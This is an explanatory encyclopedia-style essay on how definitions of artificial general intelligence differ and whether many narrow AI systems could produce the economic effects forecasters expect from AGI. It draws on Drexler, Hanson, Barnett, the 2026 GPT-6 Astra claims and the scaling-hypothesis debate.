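# Narrow AI and Artificial General Intelligence in Economic and Capability Forecasts

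## What narrow and general mean, and what it would be to substitute one for the other

Narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) is software built or trained to do one task or a small family of related tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that would match people across most cognitive tasks, or could learn to. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, fall between the two. A developer trains one model on a broad range of text and other data, and users use it for many tasks without rebuilding it for each. People disagree about whether any general-purpose model is AGI yet, and the answer depends partly on how AGI is defined.

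Many forecasters who predict very large economic change, such as the automation of most work or a jump in the growth rate, treat the arrival of AGI as the trigger. Others expect a growing number of narrow systems to bring about much the same change without any general system.

### Narrow systems, and where the term "AGI" came from

A chess engine takes a position, lists the legal moves, looks ahead through the possible replies, scores the resulting positions and returns the move that leads to the best one. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, remark that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that outplays Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever. The engine's skill at chess does not carry over to any other task.

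AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is also narrow, though it learned from data. It takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts the positions of the atoms in the folded protein. Its designers trained it on structures that biologists had determined by experiment, and built the network specifically for predicting structures.

Calling a system "narrow" is therefore not a judgement of its quality. Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is narrow but superhuman, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

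The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Few people adopted the phrase at the time, but it spread after Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin made it the title of a book they edited in 2007. Goldfeder and colleagues credit Goertzel and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, with popularising it. The early users were a small and rather embattled group who thought the field had lost its ambition. They did not treat human ability as a ceiling; Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Usage has since drifted, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains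 in the same article that many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence or consciousness.

Consciousness belongs to a different pair of terms, "weak" and "strong" AI, which the philosopher John Searle introduced in 1980. The weak view is that a computer is a useful tool for studying the mind, and the strong view is that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. Neither view concerns breadth. A system that did every human job with no inner life would be fully general but would not support the strong view. People still confuse the two pairs. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson used "strong AI" for machines able to do the work that humans get paid for, which is a claim about breadth and usefulness.

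### Doing against learning, and how much of the world

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, sort definitions of AGI along two axes. One is capability, meaning whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or must be able to learn them. The other is scope, which can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

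Six definitions recur in the debate. Legg and Marcus Hutter published theirs in 2007, under the name "universal intelligence". OpenAI's charter has another. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, set out the "Levels of AGI" framework at Google DeepMind, and Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, built theirs on the psychology of human testing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks for AI, gives its own in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a replacement for AGI, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Going by the wording of each, they fall on the axes roughly like this:

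| Definition | Do or learn | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Do | Every computable environment |
| OpenAI's charter | Do | Most economically valuable work |
| Morris and colleagues | Do, with some weight on learning | A wide range of cognitive tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Do, with learning as one component | The cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult |
| ARC Prize | Learn | Any skill a human can acquire |
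| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learn | Anything humans can do, plus useful tasks they cannot |

Legg and Hutter's is the only one of the six that comes as a formula. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore count for most. No program can compute K in general, so anyone who wants to use the measure has to approximate it. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as infeasible, partly on the strength of the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single algorithm is best on every problem. That theorem gives all problems equal weight and Legg and Hutter's sum does not, so it does less damage than it seems to. Their other objection is harder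 to answer: nothing with finite resources could be strong across so large a set of environments.

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is the closest to what economic forecasters care about, but it is hard to test because the list of valuable work keeps growing and someone would have to measure the system against all of it. The reasons given for rejecting a definition can also vary within a single paper. Goldfeder and colleagues' table of failed definitions lists the charter's sentence twice, once under OpenAI's name, where it fails for being impossible to assess, and once credited to Morris and colleagues, where it fails for being inconsistent.

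Morris and colleagues proposed a grid that separates narrow from general systems on one axis and has six levels of performance on the other. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper lists the levels as no AI, emerging (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better), competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), expert (the 90th), virtuoso (the 99th), and superhuman (better than everyone). The grid as reprinted in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) classifies the chess machine Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as virtuoso narrow AI, and lists virtuoso general AI as "not yet achieved". One principle behind the grid is to judge a system's potential, not its deployment. An AGI in this sense could exist in a laboratory for years without affecting the economy, so a forecaster who uses the framework has to predict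 the economic effects separately.

Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether an AI can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of test results. It gives them ten components, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and speed. Each is worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Researchers call such a profile "jagged", meaning that the system performs strongly on some tasks but fails at others that people find no harder.

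The overall score obscures some of this. Because the ten parts are added together, a model with full marks on nine and zero for memory storage would score 90%, but an employee who retained nothing new from one day to the next would be of little use in many jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that a score does not directly predict automation. They also leave open how much help a system may have. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how a claim of AGI would fare under different families of definition, points out that they never state whether performance under a user's prompting is enough.

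Goldfeder and colleagues' replacement has a clear measure, the speed at which a system learns new skills. Its scope is less clear because it includes tasks outside the human range only where they have "utility", which the paper doesn't define.

### Generality by degrees, and AI defined by its effects

That proposal rests on the claim that humans are not general either. People are good at what evolution fitted them for and poor at most other things, including chess, so on this view "human-level generality" is a contradiction in terms. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that the argument confuses general with universal intelligence. He holds that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of any of these. Both sides could be right about their own sense of "general",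 and the exchange does little to settle whether a machine could match the range of things humans can do.

A different objection is that generality comes in degrees, so it is odd to ask when AGI will arrive. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in a 2025 paper on how to characterise AI agents, treat generality as one of four graded properties, along with autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. A system then has a profile across the four, and "AGI" is at most a label that somebody gives to a range of profiles. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reached a similar view by 2024. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes him as no longer thinking of AGI as "a moment in time". If that is right, two forecasters can agree about every future system and still give dates years apart, because they set different thresholds for AGI.

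One way to avoid this difficulty is to define the target by its consequences. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't require generality, so a single system that could do everything would qualify if it had that effect, and so would ten thousand narrow systems that had it together. However, an observer can confirm a transformation only once it is well under way, and the effect depends on prices, laws and firms' willingness to adopt the technology as well as on what the technology can do. Transformative AI is still a more useful target than AGI for comparing narrow and general AI, because a forecast of AGI that takes the economic effect for granted assumes part of what the comparison is meant to settle.

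### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide for themselves, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces an account of the briefing from *The New Stack*, in which Brockman also described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". AGI had once been a contractual trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman said that this no longer applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems generally smarter than humans. This differs from the charter's test of economically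 valuable work, and a model could meet either standard without meeting the other.

Within days, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). His post also advertised the Nvidia processors behind Astra, and he had lately dismissed the term as effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that earlier in the year he had said AGI was already here, but under a much more modest definition, which an AI agent would meet by making a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero, a limit that an investor who heard only the word "AGI" would not have known about.

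ARC Prize, which had tested Astra, declined to call it AGI. On the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, the model scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around it. OpenAI's launch post quoted the foundation's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That claim is limited to the benchmark, and ARC Prize wrote that the games have fixed rules and closed goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. It still called the result meaningful progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

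Researchers differ in the same ways the definitions do. Agüera y Arcas judges by scope, and holds that language models became AGI years ago, once people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher like Goertzel, judges by learning. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first. It is not clear that more facts about Astra would resolve their disagreement.

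A week after the launch, the AGI Society, the research association that organizes the field's annual conference, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. It then compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed. These include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation; Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen; Nilsson's employment test; and a list of ten varied tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Astra had strong results in several of the areas that such proposals cover, but nobody had tested it directly in others.

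### Two kinds of substitution

The AGI Society's comparison also distinguishes what several AI systems can do together from what any one of them can do alone. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased internal model had produced the proof, which still awaited independent scrutiny, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. This division of labour matters a good deal for a claim about what Astra can do, though not for a customer who only wants the theorem.

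Much of the argument over narrow AI extends a customer's view, in which only the output matters, to the whole economy. If separate systems can together design the drugs, write the software and run the warehouses, it may make no economic difference that none of them could do the others' work. But a general system may be valuable precisely for the work that falls between the narrow systems, or that nobody foresaw when building them. Substitution in this sense means using narrow systems to produce what forecasts expect from AGI, and the question is whether they can.

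Substitution has a second sense, which concerns evidence. Forecasters cannot observe general ability directly, so they look at scores on separate tasks. This works tolerably well with people, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes how AI researchers treat scores on batteries of benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science, as evidence for or against general intelligence in machines, largely without reference to the study of human testing. The inference fails for a chess engine, whose rating is no evidence of its ability at anything else. A general-purpose model may be more like a person in this respect, or it may only have trained on more of the tests. The two senses of substitution are independent. Narrow systems might transform an economy even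 if their scores were no evidence of general ability, and benchmark scores might accurately track progress toward AGI even if the large economic effects came only once it arrived. Besides the question about production, forecasters therefore need to ask whether scores on separate tasks can stand in for general ability.

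## The argument that many specialised systems could do the work of one general system

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, has given probably the most detailed account of how narrow systems might together produce what forecasters expect from AGI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services", a model in which a large and growing collection of services has general ability collectively, without any single service needing to have it. Drexler was arguing against the view, common among AI risk researchers at the time, that advanced AI would arrive as a single agent with its own goals that kept rewriting itself to become more capable.

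### Services, and the service of making new ones

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. In translation, one of Drexler's main examples, the system receives text, returns a translation and is then finished. The task is limited but the system's knowledge need not be, so a translation system could draw on deep knowledge of chemistry or philosophy and still only translate. Services can also call on other services, as when a self-driving car combines separate components for perception, planning and guidance.

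Drexler then separates learning a task from doing it. People do both with the same brain, often at the same time, so the two are easy to confuse. He points out that we call a child intelligent for learning quickly but an expert intelligent for performing well, and that an expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems. Software developers routinely separate the two. They train a system, freeze it, test it and release it, and the released version does not have to learn anything. They can also collect experience from every copy in use. If N cars send back their driving data, the developer gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and can spread the cost of training over all N.

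Drexler then treats AI development as one more service. If AI can gradually take over any human task, and AI research consists of human tasks, then AI can gradually take over AI research. He lists tasks such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and argues that none of them needs a system that can do everything. When he wrote, researchers had already automated parts of the search for network designs, although people still had to decide which range of designs to search. Better development services would produce better services of every kind, including development services, so progress could accelerate without any system modifying itself.

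What remains is to explain how a collection of bounded services could amount to general intelligence. Drexler pictures all tasks as points in a space with many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a patch, like a tile. This is partly a metaphor and partly a proposal for how to build the thing. A neural network would turn the description of a task into a list of numbers q, and the description of each service into a list k. A program would then compare them, for example by cosine similarity,

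cos θ = q · k / (|q| |k|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The program would pass the task to the service that matched it best. If nothing matched well, a development service would train something new, and the client would wait longer and pay more the first time. Drexler notes that Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, was already using this kind of lookup to match products to customers on a scale of billions.

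The claim that such a collection could do anything an AGI could do is nearly true by definition. Drexler writes that "comprehensive" in his model is effectively equivalent to "general" in AGI, so anyone who thinks an AGI agent could offer more has either misunderstood the model or doubts that it is feasible or coherent. The more interesting question is whether it is feasible. Alibaba's system is evidence that the lookup works at scale, but it is much weaker evidence that a program can tell which specialist an unfamiliar task needs, or that a development service can produce a good specialist on request.

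Drexler thought that somebody would probably build general agents unless actively prevented, because people have wanted to for so long. But he claimed that the practical incentive is weak, since customers pay for translations, designs and proofs, and AI services could supply all of these.

More recent versions of the idea use language models as the parts. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, credit Drexler and describe a "patchwork AGI" made of agents that each fall short of AGI. In their example of producing a financial report, one agent finds market news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse the trends, and a fourth directs the others and writes the report. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) likewise treats AGI as a reference point for breadth, and argues that societies of modular specialists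 are a more attainable way to get the practical benefits. The patchwork is only partly a case for narrow AI, however, because Tomašev and colleagues allow that its agents may be copies of one base model, which would already have much of the system's breadth.

### Hanson's case for many small tools

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reached a similar view from the history of innovation. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, his response to Drexler's report, he distinguishes two kinds of "lumpiness". Tasks are lumpy if one system has to do many of them together, and innovation is lumpy if much of the progress comes in a single large step. Drexler argued that tasks are not very lumpy, and Hanson had argued for years that innovation isn't either. Hanson could be right and Drexler wrong if a general system emerged from thousands of small improvements.

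In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that in schools, firms and whole industries, most of the value of knowledge lies in many specific tools, and relatively little in the most general ones. If a typical innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will have small effects. A 1% improvement to a tool that accounts for a thousandth of output adds a hundred-thousandth to the total. He also cited the record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the largest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement. His other example was academic citation counts, which follow much the same distribution in every field. He saw no reason to expect intelligence to be different, and thought that human brains are smart mainly because they contain many powerful modules that are not fully general.

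This argument relies on analogies, and some are weaker than others. Citations, for example, measure the credit that academics give each other, which may not track economic value. Hanson's estimate that human-level AI was at least a century away also rested partly on the claim that experienced AI researchers agreed it was not close, and they no longer agree on that. He said he would change his mind if he saw big single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. General-purpose language models are an obvious candidate, because training on one large body of text produced one model that could translate, summarise and program. Hanson could reply that the chips, data and methods behind these models improved in many small steps. Both may be true, since steady progress in the inputs is compatible with a sudden increase in the number of tasks that one product can do.

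Hanson also compares AI systems to firms. Economists have long studied why firms make some things themselves and buy others. Firms tend to make what has to fit closely with their main decisions, or what would be hard to specify in a contract, and buy the rest. Hanson notes that most scholars do not expect unregulated firms to grow without limit, and he thinks people who expect one huge AI system are repeating an old mistake about monopoly. On this view, the case for a general system depends on how much is lost when work passes from one service to another.

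### Training the whole, dividing the task and combining the parts

Hanson's essay also quotes Drexler's critics, including the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Shah noted that "end-to-end" training, in which developers adjust a whole system based on its final results instead of designing and testing each part, had beaten more structured approaches in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be doing so in robotics. He accepted that services would come before AGI, because structured approaches tend to work sooner and with less computing power, but he expected a single general agent to outperform the services at most tasks once somebody could build one.

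Drexler gave two replies to this kind of argument in his report. The first was that specialists can learn things that training on the final task would miss. A system that learned only from driving would rarely see a child run after a ball, which is common in playgrounds, so a car would do better with a separately trained model of human behaviour. This is a good argument for broad training data, but a general model can have that too. The second was that nobody could say what it would mean to train one system end to end on conversation, driving and AI research, when developers had trouble transferring skills between similar video games. That was reasonable in 2019. Predicting the next word has since turned out to be a single training task that helps with a very wide range of others, though driving is not obviously one of them.

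Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued that many complex tasks do not divide into separable parts. He thought that even when they do, requiring people to understand each module and its connections would make the result uncompetitive, and that services needing similar abilities would be more efficient as one system. Hanson's essay quotes a related worry from the blogger Peter McCluskey about curing cancer. In Drexler's model, people would split this task into narrower goals and check each one, which might delay a cure by hours or by months compared with an agent that pursued the cure directly. McCluskey had no realistic example where the delay would create a strong incentive to use the agent, but he found this one close enough to be unsettling.

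Drexler answered that complex work has a structure whoever does it, and that moving the work inside one opaque system reproduces that structure but hides it. Hanson adds that even the best machine-learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and that larger ones will need more. This seems right, but I doubt it settles much, because parts of one network can exchange information in whatever form training produced, while separate services have to pass it through an interface that somebody specified.

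Ngo also argued that combining modules to do well on new tasks is itself hard, and needs a broad understanding of the world. If so, the general system comes back in as the coordinator. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, offer an economic model that helps to separate the issues. They give every worker, human or AI, a score for coding, a score for writing and a score for coordination. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills in the two tasks,

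L = 2 / (1/ȳ₁ + 1/ȳ₂),

so a weakness in either one drags down the result. A coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of 1.8 when working alone, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 and 5, which gives a competence of 5. A single AI that scored 4 on both tasks would beat every one of these workers individually and still lose to the team, other things being equal.

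Coordination determines how large a team can usefully become. In the model's worked example, output per worker peaks at a team size of 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, where c is the average coordination score. The best size is six when c is 0.75, and it grows without limit as c approaches 1. The example also includes specialist coordinators, who score 1 on both tasks and would earn 0.70 alone but 2.41 in a team of seven. They are valuable without being good at anything else because Imas and colleagues gave coordination a score of its own. That assumption limits the example as an answer to Ngo, since it leaves open whether a real system could coordinate specialists well without understanding their work.

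The tests they cite from other researchers are discouraging for assembled systems. Cemri and colleagues (2025) found that teams of language-model agents failed on 41–87% of tasks across a set of benchmark workflows, because agents misunderstood each other, lost context when handing work over or checked it badly. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that adding agents lowered performance by 39–70% on planning tasks whose steps had to be done in order. These agents ran on language models with broad knowledge, so narrowness was probably not the main cause, and it is hard to see why narrower systems would coordinate better. Tomašev and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect AI agents to coordinate better than people do, because agents can exchange information very quickly and may be copies of one model, and they think standard communication protocols will make agents cheaper to connect.

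The essayist Gwern Branwen raised a different problem in 2016, before Drexler's report. He distinguished "tools", which give an answer for a person to act on, from agents, which act for themselves. He argued that agents would win in the market because they don't have to wait for a person. He also argued that they would become more intelligent, because a system that can choose its actions can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to spend on a problem. If he is right, firms that keep their AI as tools will lose to firms that use agents.

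Drexler's model can accommodate part of Gwern's argument, because it allows agents with bounded tasks and leaves the choice of data and experiments to the development services. The argument also bears only indirectly on narrow AI, since an agent can be narrow, as a Go program that chooses its own moves is. It favours general systems only where an agent has to act in settings too varied for any specialist, and that case depends on the same disputed question of how well work can be divided.

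### What a shared general model does to the costs

Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI described GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. In 2023 the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued that the report's main gap was that it did not account for such models. It had given him the impression, which Drexler may not have intended, that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest. That is very wasteful once training is expensive. Developers can instead train one general model and then fine-tune it for each task by training it further on a small amount of data.

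Barnett illustrated the difference with made-up figures. Suppose that automating any task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, suppose that a general model costs $999 billion, and that adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. For n tasks, the bill in billions of dollars is 1,000n in the first case and 999 + n in the second:

| Tasks automated | Separate systems | General model plus adaptation |
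|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion |

The first task costs the same to automate either way, but each later one costs a thousandth as much with the general model. This changes the pace of automation as well as the total cost. With separate systems, firms would automate tasks slowly as the economy grew, starting with the most profitable. With the general model, they could automate almost nothing until somebody had spent the $999 billion, and almost everything soon afterwards. Barnett described this as one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

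He expected the real transition to be somewhat less abrupt, because models become more general gradually. He guessed that going from automating a few valuable tasks to automating nearly all of them would take between 5 and 10 further tenfold increases in training computation, and that 5 would mean a fast transition. The example also depends on the adaptation cost being low for every task. If the general model were no help with 20 of the 100 tasks, and these still cost $1 trillion each, the total would be about $21 trillion, nearly all of it for those 20. Most tasks would then be automated in a burst and the remaining 20 only after a long delay, which would matter a great deal if those 20 were bottlenecks for the rest.

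Running costs may still lead developers back to specialised models. A general model is usually larger than any one task requires, and its owner pays for the extra computation with every use. Barnett therefore expected developers to compress models after fine-tuning them, at least for tasks like translation that do not need much breadth. A model that did the work of a chief executive might have to stay general. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that specialised models may remain slightly cheaper even if the most capable general ones fall in price. The savings have to cover the cost of making the specialised model. One that costs $1 million to make and saves a tenth of a cent per use would need a billion uses to break even, which is plausible for translation but not for most office work. Direct comparisons are needed to establish whether the specialised model also does the task better.

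On this account, the economy could contain many specialised systems, most of them descended from a few general models. Barnett expected only a few firms to be able to afford the general models, and a flaw in one of those models could spread to every system built on it. The important change for forecasters is that a fairly general system would have to come before the narrow systems that might do most of the work.

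When Drexler reviewed his own report in 2023, he acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas language models were one general technology that could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a general system would be more complicated than a set of services, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he held that the abstract model still fitted well, because developers were adapting general models to particular roles through fine-tuning and prompts, so generality was making specialisation easier. He also still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than a well-organised set of narrower ones.

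### Automating office work one skill at a time

In 2025, a version of this idea came up in a dispute about automating office work. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that existing training methods would be enough to automate such work, even if nobody discovered better ones, as long as developers collected enough data on each task. They mainly had in mind reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. A developer would need examples of each skill and a way to score the results, and could then repeat the process for the next skill. The product might be one model, but its abilities would accumulate much as Drexler's services do.

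Patel disagreed, arguing that employees are valuable largely because they learn on the job. They pick up how a particular firm works, notice their own mistakes and improve with practice, while a language model does not learn from doing a job in this way. Developers could train many skills in advance and still miss those a worker learns only after starting.

This challenges Drexler's separation of learning from doing. Pooled training is very efficient for skills that many workers share. Training a model in a skill for $100,000 costs ten cents per user if a million people need it, but the full $100,000 if the skill is knowing how one manager likes her reports. Douglas and Bricken's position is therefore strongest for standard software and common procedures. It can extend further if a model can pick up local details from documents a user supplies, without retraining, or if training on some skills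 improves others enough that fewer need to be trained separately.

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, which gave some support to Patel's description of the models, though not to his conclusion. By the end of October 2026, Imas and colleagues had seen no large effects on employment, but they had seen leaner start-ups and steady or rising demand for experienced managers. They attributed this mainly to AI being poor at coordination. AI's failure to learn on the job could produce much the same pattern, so the employment record so far does not show which explanation is right, or whether more task data would be enough to change the pattern.

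## Arguments over whether scaling leads to general competence

Douglas and Bricken's plan for office work adds skills one at a time, each with its own data. Many AI researchers hope for a cheaper route, in which a large enough model trained on enough varied data picks up skills that nobody trained separately. If they are right, general competence will be a by-product of scale, and many narrow systems will be stopgaps. Critics doubt this for several quite different reasons, some of which also count against narrow systems.

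### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Building in that knowledge helps at first, he wrote, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method overtakes it as computation gets cheaper. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same pattern appeared in Go about 20 years later, and in speech recognition statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

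The methods that won in these examples were general, but the systems they produced were narrow. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, was a general framework but had to learn each game separately. Sutton replied that DeepMind had not been trying to build one agent for all the games. The bitter lesson could therefore be entirely correct in an economy of narrow systems, and a forecast that general methods will lead to general competence needs a further argument.

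Gwern Branwen made one such argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. A language model's error in predicting text can be measured in bits per character, roughly the information it lacks about what comes next. An untrained model has an error of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers this to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. Sentences start to make sense at about 2 bits, and people score about 0.7.

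Most of what we would call understanding lies in the last part of that range. Always choosing the right pronoun for a person, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", saves a model less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of who is alive, or knowing that ice cream in a freezer does not melt, saves even less. But once a model has learned the easy patterns, only such errors remain, so further improvement has to come from fixing them. Memorising can't fix enough of them. A network needs less capacity to store thousands of sums than to learn to add, but the internet contains too many sums to store, and eventually the most compact way to predict them is to do arithmetic.

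Gwern distinguished two versions of the scaling hypothesis. In the strong version, developers only need to find an architecture that scales and then make it larger, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to predict so much varied data. In the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, researchers still have to invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind, but each part can then scale.

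As a claim about the limit, the argument is strong. If a model could continue any text as well as a person could, it is hard to think of a written test of understanding that it would fail. It is weaker as a claim about what training will actually achieve, and Gwern gave the reasons himself. Reaching that level might take more text than exists, or the model might go on absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. He used a formula that OpenAI researchers had fitted to earlier models,

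L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where L is the error per token (a word or part of a word) and C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these, which gives an error of 1.73. A thousand times more computation gives 1.24, a fall of 28%. The formula predicts the error but not the skills that come with it. When he asked what a model at the lower figure would be able to do, Gwern answered that he did not know, and that he knew of nobody who did.

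GPT-3 persuaded him because it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he judged that the hypothesis had held up. An opposing essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. That prediction now looks poor, since language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, as Patel reminded Sutton. However, developers had by then added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so this success does not cleanly test whether text prediction alone is enough.

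Sutton doubts that language models clearly illustrate his own lesson. They use massive computation but also a great deal of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He told Patel that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. This distinction seems too sharp, since people write constantly about what happens when somebody drops a glass or raises a price. It is more convincing for things nobody has written down, such as what a particular client likes. Sutton thinks the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, which supports Patel's argument about learning on the job.

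Sutton's other objection is that he sees nothing in gradient descent, the standard training procedure, that would favour solutions that also work on new cases. The procedure adjusts a network to reduce its errors on the examples it has seen, and several solutions may fit those examples. Gwern's suggested answer is that a large network behaves like an average over many smaller ones and so tends to find simple solutions, though he acknowledged that researchers heavily dispute why large networks generalise. Sutton described the bitter lesson as an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

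### First steps that may lead nowhere

Sutton's caution about predicting the future from the past record has an older and more hostile version. In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained of a "first-step fallacy", a term the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up. The fallacy is to assume that AI research has been moving along a continuum towards human-like intelligence, so that any improvement in any program counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

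Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes four fallacies behind the field's repeated cycles of optimism and disappointment. The first is that progress on narrow tasks is progress towards general intelligence. Commentators and companies had described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3 as first steps towards something more general. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Mitchell and Dreyfus both think the obstacle is common sense, the background knowledge that people use without noticing. She adds that neural networks often get the right answers by "shortcut learning", picking up statistical associations that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere, so a benchmark named after reading comprehension may measure something much narrower. *On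 the Measure of a Model* (2025) extends this doubt to tests modelled on human intelligence, questioning whether they measure anything stable.

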